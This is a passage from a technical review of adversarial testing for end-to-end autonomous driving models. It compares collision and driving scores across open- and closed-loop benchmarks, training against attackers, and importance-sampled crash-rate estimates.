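| Segment completion | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |
| Route completion | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Drivable-area score | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Ego progress | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.737 | 0.711 |
| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

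The driving score multiplies route completion by an average of moment-by-moment scores for safety, progress and comfort. It roughly halved for both models. The no-collision score fell steeply while the drivable-area score rose slightly, so the attack worked by causing collisions rather than by forcing the ego vehicle off the road.

Ego progress barely changed, probably because the platform scores it frame by frame only while a run lasts, so a run that ends in a crash isn't penalized for the road left undriven. Route completion counts that road, and it fell by 20 to 23 points.

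UniAD starts 6.1 points ahead of VAD in segment completion, drops by 46.9 points to VAD's 39.8, and ends 1.0 point behind. That last difference amounts to about five segments. Treating the runs as independent, its standard error is

√(0.398 × 0.602 / 500 + 0.408 × 0.592 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points, so the test cannot rank the two models under attack. The 7.1-point difference between their drops has a standard error of about 3.9 points and could also be chance. Results for individual segments might settle it, since both models drove the same ones.

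The generated images make the result harder to interpret. On a separate set of scenes, UniAD scored 37.9 for detecting surrounding objects with real photographs and 18.5 with generated versions. Its score for recognising the drivable road fell much less, from 69.2 to 63.1. Geng and colleagues show one segment in which both models crash. They attribute the failures to the attack because the images look realistic. The same generator also supplied the images for the normal runs, which both models mostly completed.

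But subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove the problem. A model that detects other cars late may still get through steady traffic, where they move predictably, and then crash when one cuts in. Some of the 46.9 points could therefore come from the combination of poor images and an attack. Some could also come from attacks that no driver would have survived, since the platform does not check whether a crash was avoidable.

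### The same models in open and closed loop

Generating images for every step of a closed loop is expensive, so many tests of camera-based models use a fixed video instead.

In October 2026, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues ran two newer models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, through both open-loop and closed-loop tests (*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*). The open-loop test was Challenger, a set of 156 generated scenes in which one car cuts in on, tailgates or blocks the ego vehicle (Xu, Li and colleagues, *Challenger*, 2025). The closed-loop test was *NeuroNCAP* (2024), which places a stationary, oncoming or side-on vehicle in a reconstructed street and lets the model drive. SparseDrive collided in 1.00% of cases on Challenger and 28.0% on NeuroNCAP, and DiffusionDrive collided in 1.67% and 37.5%.

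The gap between those percentages looks larger than it is because Challenger scores each three-second plan separately, about 39 per scene, while NeuroNCAP scores whole runs. If plans failed independently at a rate of 1.67%, about 48% of scenes would contain at least one failed plan. In practice failures cluster, so the true share would be lower.

A better check is whether a change that improves one result also improves the other. Seyam and colleagues trained each model further on several kinds of generated scenes, 50 scenes at a time. For their own method, they copied the part of the model that plans and fed it the true positions of other vehicles instead of images. This made it cheap to search for attacks that defeat that particular model. They discarded the 15% of attacks for which they found no safe escape, and used an escape path as the correct answer for each of the others. The table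 gives collision rates in percent, averaged over three training runs except in the first row:

| Further training | SparseDrive, open loop | SparseDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, open loop | DiffusionDrive, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 28.0 | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| Recovering from off-course positions | 0.94 | 23.8 | 0.86 | 34.7 |
| Scripted hazards | 0.91 | 17.9 | 0.78 | 34.3 |
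| Challenger-style scenes | 0.87 | 19.1 | 0.63 | 38.8 |
| Attacks aimed at the model | 0.86 | 12.2 | 1.02 | 19.2 |

For DiffusionDrive, the Challenger-style scenes gave the best open-loop result and the worst closed-loop result. A developer who saw only the open-loop results would have chosen that version and gained nothing in closed loop. Seyam and colleagues conclude that open-loop Challenger results do not track closed-loop safety. The evidence is strong for DiffusionDrive but weak for SparseDrive, whose open-loop and closed-loop results fall in nearly the same order.

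The mismatch may be due as much to the choice of scenes as to open-loop testing. Xu and colleagues kept a scene in Challenger only if the ego vehicle could drive its recorded path safely, so a model can pass by continuing as the human driver did and ignoring the other car, whereas continuing on course in NeuroNCAP usually leads to a crash.

Xie, Shi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in *RiskStage* (November 2026). They inserted a hostile car into 119 of 150 recorded scenes and left the other 31 without one. In open-loop tests, the share of plans that led to a collision rose from 2.5 to 19.5% for UniAD, from 2.1 to 20.4% for VAD and from 1.9 to 18.8% for DiffusionDrive. The higher figures are averages that include the 31 scenes without a hostile car, which lowers them. If the models collided as often in those scenes as in ordinary scenes generally, their collision rates with a hostile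 car present were about 23 to 25%.

Xie and colleagues then trained the models further on different mixtures of normal and adversarial scenes. All three had their lowest open-loop collision rates under attack after further training on adversarial scenes alone, but they scored best in closed loop when 25% or 50% of the scenes were adversarial. UniAD's closed-loop score was 0.331 with no adversarial scenes, 0.413 with 25% and 0.238 with 75%, although its open-loop collision rate was lower at 75% than at 25%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the closed-loop test had only ten scenes, none with an added attacker, and each mixture had one training run.

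### Newer models and sudden hazards

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* by putting the same hazard into both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In each hazard scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Two of the three models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, build on networks trained on both images and text, while the third, LAW, does not. Each hazard scene has a control with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian. The open-loop test used 200 such pairs and the closed-loop test 163.

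All figures in the table are percentages. "Trained" refers to the model after five rounds of further training on recorded expert drives. The model's plans never moved the car during this training.

| Model | Open loop: collision-free | Closed loop: hit the pedestrian | Closed loop: passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 26.1 | 35.6 | 59.5 |
| AutoVLA, trained | 57.9 | 74.9 | 22.7 |
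| ReCogDrive, original | 39.0 | 43.6 | 15.3 |
| ReCogDrive, trained | 76.5 | 9.8 | 42.9 |
| LAW, original | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LAW, trained | 79.1 | 0.0 | 22.7 |

AutoVLA's open-loop result more than doubled, but so did the rate at which it hit the pedestrian in closed loop. ReCogDrive improved on both tests. An open-loop gain is therefore not enough to tell whether closed-loop driving got better or worse. Two more rounds of closed-loop training reduced AutoVLA's collision rate to 12.3%.

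LAW's original version had the best open-loop result because it barely moved, with or without a pedestrian. In closed loop, it covered about 4% of the expected distance. All its control runs ended without incident, and none of its hazard runs got past the pedestrian's crossing point. Subtracting the hazard rate (0%) from the control rate (100%) would give a drop of 100 points, even though the car was nearly stationary in both conditions.

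Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original version passed safely in one of five trials, the version trained in open loop in four, and the version trained further in closed loop in two. In simulation, the closed-loop version had passed safely in 85.9% of runs, twice the rate of the open-loop version. The track results do not support the simulated ranking, but five trials are too few to overturn it.

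In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on real photographs, changing only the pixels of one inserted object and its shadow. The object, a pedestrian or a stationary car, stands or arrives where the ego's front bumper would be in half a second to two seconds. Each model plans once with the original images and once with the edited ones. The researchers check both plans against the object, and the difference is the safety the model gains by seeing it. Unlike a small drop in performance, a small difference is a bad sign.

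With a stationary car two seconds ahead, seeing the car raised the share of safe plans by these amounts over 3,228 scenes:

| Model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 1.9 |

On 1,045 scenes closer to its training data, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian. This was the best result in the study, but 62% of the model's plans were unsafe. The test is open-loop, so it doesn't count reactions a model would have made at its next planning step.

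The models seem to have more trouble acting on a hazard than seeing it. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian appeared, the reasoning usually changed to include slowing down or stopping, but the planned braking was mostly not hard enough. Seyam and colleagues likewise found that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its NeuroNCAP collisions.

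Ordinary training may make this worse. Over three stages of training, ReCogDrive's score on the standard NAVSIM test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8, while its gain from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead, measured below 20 km/h, shrank from 10.4 to 4.9 to 3.3 points. The first drop in that gain coincided with a change in how the model produces its plans. Brief training on edited scenes taught an intermediate version to brake, with almost no drop in its NAVSIM score.

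These results show how newer models handle sudden danger from a pedestrian stepping out or a stationary car. They don't measure how much driving performance drops in adversarial traffic, because neither hazard is a hostile driver.

### Why the drops do not fit in one ranking

It would be convenient to put all these models in one table, ordered by how much they lose. The attackers alone make that unsafe. Xie and colleagues ran the original versions of three models on scenes from their own generator and from two others, Challenger and SafeMVDrive, and checked for collisions over three seconds each time. These are the open-loop collision rates in percent:

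| Scenes from | Number of scenes | UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskStage | 150 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Challenger | 83 | 13.8 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| SafeMVDrive | 31 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 44.8 |

DiffusionDrive is far ahead on Challenger's scenes but far behind on SafeMVDrive's. The difference between 4.2% and 44.8% is much too large to be chance, even with only 31 scenes.

Closed-loop rankings can also reverse from one test to another. Seyam and colleagues found that SparseDrive collided less often than DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP. In *Gen-NCAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues ran both models, along with UniAD and VAD, on 300 closed-loop scenarios of eight types. DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate of the four models and SparseDrive had the highest.

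Even within one study, attacks that adapt to the model can differ in type from one model to another. The attacks Seyam and colleagues found against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches, while those against SparseDrive included both.

The rule for counting a failure also matters. On Challenger's scenes, Xu and colleagues reported three-second collision rates of 7.0% for UniAD, 9.1% for VAD and 3.6% for DiffusionDrive. Xie and colleagues reported 13.8%, 20.2% and 4.2% for the same models, but they checked each planned path for contact ten times a second, gave every scene equal weight and used about half as many scenes. However much each change contributed, VAD's rate more than doubled while DiffusionDrive's rose by about a sixth, so no single conversion factor would make the two sets of figures comparable.

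Baselines differ even more. Geng and colleagues use replayed traffic in generated images as their baseline, and Xu and colleagues use real photographs. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each route in the CARLA simulator with a version that contains something unfamiliar, such as a new obstacle. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) cites the average drop in success rate on Fail2Drive as 22.8%, without specifying whether that means percentage points or a share of the baseline. That drop measures the effect of unfamiliar conditions, only some of which involve other drivers. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that a version of ReCogDrive succeeded in 29.4% of runs on a closed-loop benchmark of 280 safety-relevant scenarios, but there are no matching normal runs from which to calculate a drop.

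The images themselves can impair a model, by amounts that vary between tests. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that a model trained on real photographs cannot be tested fairly in CARLA because its images look synthetic. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of their own image generator by redrawing the normal scenes without an attacker. DiffusionDrive's average collision rate rose from 0.10% to 0.16%, a large relative increase but still far below the 1.67% it reached under attack. Adding redrawn normal scenes to a closed-loop test would help show how much of a loss comes from the images, but not whether the generator draws an aggressively driven car as well as an ordinary one.

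Other tests attack the model's inputs. *Off the Rails* (2026) adds adversarial patches to the cameras' view, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupts the text that some driving models receive. Both attacks can cause collisions even if no other driver changes behavior, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model copes with hostile traffic.

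## Does a small drop show that a policy will cope with other traffic?

A policy can lose little under attack because it trained against that attacker. Suppose a policy trained in ordinary traffic falls from 85% to 50% success under attack, while one trained against the attacker falls from 60% to 57%. The second policy's 3-point drop doesn't show how that policy would perform against a different attacker or among ordinary drivers of an unfamiliar kind.

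### Learning one attacker's habits

When an attacker and an ego policy train in turns, each adapts to what the other currently does. If the attacker usually brakes hard just before a junction, the policy can learn to hang back there. That doesn't help against a car that pulls alongside and blocks a lane change, and in ordinary traffic it may make the policy miss a gap it should have taken.

That is why Zhang and colleagues left such policies out of their drop tables. But a developer also needs to know whether training against an attacker improves how a policy drives in traffic it wasn't trained on.

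The usual remedy is to test every trained policy in every traffic flow and record the results in a grid, with one row for each policy and one column for each flow. The tester then excludes the cells where a policy drove in the traffic it trained in. Comparing policies within a column is safer than comparing row averages, because after the exclusion each row's average covers a different set of flows, and some flows are harder than others.

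### The 2023 grid

Zhang and colleagues tested six policies in four ordinary traffic flows on four layouts, running 2,000 episodes for each combination (192,000 in total). Four of the policies had trained in those same flows (IDM, MACAD, CoPO and SocialComm). The other two had trained against attackers, one against FailMaker and one against SocialCommAdv. None of the test flows was adversarial, so the tests measured whether training against an attacker prepares a policy for unfamiliar ordinary traffic.

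In every column, the policy trained in that flow did best. Zhang and colleagues treat these matched results as upper bounds and leave them out of the ranking. Among the rest, the policy trained against SocialCommAdv had the highest success rate on all four layouts and the highest speed on almost all.

They then pooled the four flows and compared this policy with its two closest rivals on each layout, once for success and once for speed. Fifteen of the 16 paired tests gave p-values below 0.0001. Pooling favoured most of the rivals because their averages included the flow they had trained in. However, repeated runs of a case are not independent, so the p-values are too small. The same trained policy also drove on all four layouts, so one lucky training run could have produced a lead on all of them.

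The policy trained against FailMaker transferred worst. FailMaker had caused by far the larger drops, so a developer who chose a training partner by the size of the drop would have chosen the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy trained among FailMaker's vehicles is fragile in ordinary traffic because those vehicles attack too strongly and hardly interact as ordinary drivers do. SocialCommAdv's vehicles keep the driving skills they learned in cooperative traffic, so a policy training among them still encounters cars that queue, yield and merge.

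This is plausible, but the two flows differ in too many ways for the grid to confirm it:

- FailMaker's own vehicles often fail. A policy training among them sees little working traffic, and it might have learned just as badly in a jam that nobody intended.
- Other policies completed about one in ten FailMaker merges or fewer. A beginner would seldom get far enough to practise the rest of the route.
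- SocialCommAdv's vehicles are SocialComm's with one false input. Zhang and colleagues call the test flows completely unseen for the policy that trained among them, but one of the four was a close relative of its training traffic.
- That policy also appears to have continued from skills already learned in cooperative traffic, which would have given it a head start.

A cleaner experiment would vary the strength of one attack and keep the rest fixed. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the study that introduced ADV-0, comes closer to this. During training, its attacker chooses among 32 candidate paths for another car with probabilities proportional to

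exp(−ego's expected reward / τ).

The attacker nearly always takes the path that is worst for the ego when τ is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when τ is large. A moderate value (0.1) produced better policies than either extreme, and the study suggests that an attacker that always picks the worst path overwhelms a policy early in its training. This supports the view that training against a stronger attack can produce a worse policy. But lowering τ also makes the attacks less varied, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of stronger attacks from the effect of less variety.

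### ADV-0's grid

The ADV-0 study trained policies in five ways and tested each in five environments: replayed traffic and four attacks. Every training method used six learning algorithms and five seeds, so each row of the table averages 30 policies. "Updated" means that the attacker kept learning while the policy trained, and "fixed" means that it only chose among paths from an unchanging traffic model. The figures are crash rates in percent:

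| Trained on | Replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, updated | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| ADV-0, fixed | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Simple rule | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| Replay | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |

Policies trained on updated ADV-0 had about four fewer crashes per 100 episodes than policies trained on the simple rule, both in replay and under the ADV-0 attack. The rise in crash rate from replay to the attack hides this difference, because it was 13.0 points for both groups. For policies trained on replay, the rise was 16.5 points. The failure ratio is an even worse guide, because it favours the simple rule (1.65 against 1.82 for updated ADV-0).

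The averages are equal, but the results differ between learning algorithms. With SAC, ADV-0-trained policies went from 13.0% to 30.5%, and rule-trained policies went from 20.0% to 33.0%. The ADV-0-trained policies degraded more (17.5 points against 13.0) but were still better both before and after. With PPO, they degraded less (7.7 points against 9.3).

Whether a policy had trained on the test traffic mattered much less here than in the 2023 grid. Policies trained on the simple rule crashed more often under it than policies trained on CAT did. Policies trained on replay had the highest crash rate even in replay. These averages show little sign of the pattern the ADV-0 study describes, in which rival methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against others.

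One likely reason is that the four attacks are similar. Each redirects one car in a recorded scene, so learning to avoid one attack also helps against the others. In the 2023 grid, by contrast, all the background vehicles changed from column to column. ADV-0's grid is therefore good evidence that a policy can handle a new variant of a familiar attack, but weak evidence about traffic like FailMaker's, where dozens of hostile cars may surround the ego vehicle.

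The SAGE column is the fairest comparison, because none of the policies trained on SAGE. Policies trained on updated ADV-0 crashed in 26.3% of SAGE episodes, compared with 33.9% for those trained on replay. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since each average covers 30 policies and the spread between seeds is typically two to four points. The 0.7-point gap between updated and fixed ADV-0 could easily be due to chance.

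Training against the updated attacker did help in another comparison. Switching from the fixed to the updated attack lowered average reward from 41.0 to 39.0 for policies trained on fixed ADV-0, but only from 44.6 to 43.5 for those trained on updated ADV-0.

The ADV-0-trained policies also completed the largest share of their routes in every environment, so greater caution does not explain these results. Caution may partly explain another result, with PlanTF, a planner that had learned from human driving. Additional training with ADV-0 cut PlanTF's crash rate from 40.7 to 30.5% under SAGE and from 22.0 to 19.9% in replay. The increase in crash rate from replay to SAGE therefore shrank from 18.7 to 10.6 points. But the planner also drove more conservatively, which the study describes as trading efficiency for safety.

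### Rare events from real recordings

Every attack in the grid is artificial, so the ADV-0 study also looked for dangerous moments that had really occurred. It searched its recorded city traffic for four kinds of event: times to collision below 0.4 seconds, two vehicles crossing the same spot less than a second apart, very abrupt braking or acceleration, and paths of an unusual shape. The trained policies then drove these scenes in simulation. The results below are for traffic that reacts to the ego:

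| Trained on | Near-miss rate | Time in which only hard braking could avoid a crash | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, updated | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |
| Simple rule | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| Replay | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |

"Hard braking" means deceleration of more than 6 m/s². The ADV-0-trained policies did best on all three measures, and they also had the fewest near misses when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. These results are better evidence of transfer than another synthetic attack would be, because nobody designed the events to defeat a policy.

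It still falls short of measuring risk on the road. The study does not count collisions as near misses, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead, and the table has no crash rates to rule this out. The samples are also small. Each of the four kinds of event makes up 3.2 to 7.4% of the scenarios, or 16 to 37 scenes if those shares refer to the study's 500. The averages give each kind equal weight, however common it is, and the 500 scenarios were chosen for their complicated interactions, so a developer could not use even a perfect score to estimate how many crashes to expect per million miles.

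The study also offers a mathematical link between simulated and real performance. It proves that

reward on the road ≥ reward under attack − [√2 × γ × V / (1 − γ)] × √D.

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and V is the largest possible total reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's traffic and a traffic model trained on recordings. The proof requires real traffic to stay close to that model, which the study acknowledges is a strong assumption.

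Even if the assumption holds, the bound is too loose to certify anything. The study reports a drift of D = 0.27 after two million training steps. With that value and γ = 0.99, a common choice, the bound subtracts about 73 times V, which puts the guaranteed reward far below anything the policy could actually score. The formula is more useful as a reason to keep attackers close to normal traffic than as a forecast.

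### Weighting attacks by how often they happen

To get from adversarial tests to risk on the road, a tester needs to know how common each dangerous situation is. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built this into the test itself. They use importance sampling, a statistical method that makes rare events frequent and then corrects for having done so:

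weight of an episode = its probability in normal traffic / its probability in the test

estimated crash rate = (sum of the weights of all episodes that end in a crash) / (number of episodes).

Suppose that on real roads a neighbouring driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the tester raises this to 1 in 2. In 1,000 test encounters there are about 500 dangerous cut-ins. A policy that crashes in 20% of them, and never otherwise, crashes 100 times. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so

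estimated crash rate = 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or one crash in 50,000 encounters. Without the extra cut-ins, it would take about five million encounters to see 100 crashes.

Weighting encounters by how often they occur can reverse a ranking based on drops. Suppose policy A crashes in 20% of dangerous cut-ins and in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, while policy B crashes in 10% of dangerous cut-ins and in 1 of every 20,000 ordinary encounters. Under attack, B's success rate drops about half as much as A's. But if only 10 in every 100,000 encounters on the road are dangerous cut-ins, A crashes about 3 times per 100,000 encounters and B about 6 times.

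In the same example, a test with only 500 ordinary encounters would miss B's ordinary crashes more than 97% of the time. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but most single tests of this size would make B look safer than it is. This matters in practice because, according to a finding cited by Liu and colleagues, over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

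Weights also become unstable when the tester alters too much. If each of 20 manoeuvres is either twice or half as likely as in normal traffic, the weights can range from about one millionth to one million, and a few episodes dominate the result. Feng and colleagues therefore alter only the most dangerous car, and only at critical moments, while the others drive normally. They defined normal driving by counting, in recordings from Michigan motorways, how often drivers in each situation chose each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side.

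FailMaker's drops cannot be converted in this way. Its vehicles learned to drive from a reward, with no model of how often a human would drive that way, so the weight has no numerator. ADV-0 starts from a model of real traffic, but when it measures how many collisions the attack causes, it always uses the path with the worst predicted outcome. The other paths never appear, so no weight can recover the crashes they would have caused. At best, such a test could give a lower bound on the crash rate.

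### From a simulated crash to a rate per mile

Liu and colleagues applied the weighting to Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system they also tested in graded cases. It drove about 3,500 episodes of up to one lap each on a simulated copy of a test track with intersections, roundabouts and a main road. At each moment, the method scores possible manoeuvres by multiplying how often human drivers choose them by how likely they are to cause a crash. It then makes the most critical car more likely to attempt high-scoring manoeuvres. After weighting, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 330,000 miles.

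The graded cases could not have produced that comparison, because their collision rates depend on how many hard cases the testers included. The per-mile result depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic. That result also describes an older system, since Liu and colleagues had already reported the 3,500 episodes in a May 2025 version of the study.

To make danger as frequent as in real traffic, they made simulated drivers commit human errors, such as failing to notice one of the six nearest cars for a while, and adjusted the error rates until the mix of crash types resembled real statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, against 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in the Michigan records. This close match is less impressive than it looks, because the method tunes the errors to crash statistics. Matching the number and type of crashes also does not guarantee that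 the simulation is realistic in the seconds before each crash, when the ego has to react.

*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, reports that the approach can estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. It uses a training technique from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) to decide when each kind of danger should appear. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses realism more directly by retrieving real crashes that fit the current scene and using them to guide the simulated vehicles. It argues that existing simulations of dangerous traffic are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often each situation occurs. Weighting corrects only the bias in how often situations occur, and only if the tester's model of normal traffic is accurate.

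The Autoware estimate also leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect another vehicle, because Liu and colleagues gave the system the true positions of all other vehicles. They name this omission, along with the realism of simulated human drivers, as a main obstacle to predicting performance on the road.
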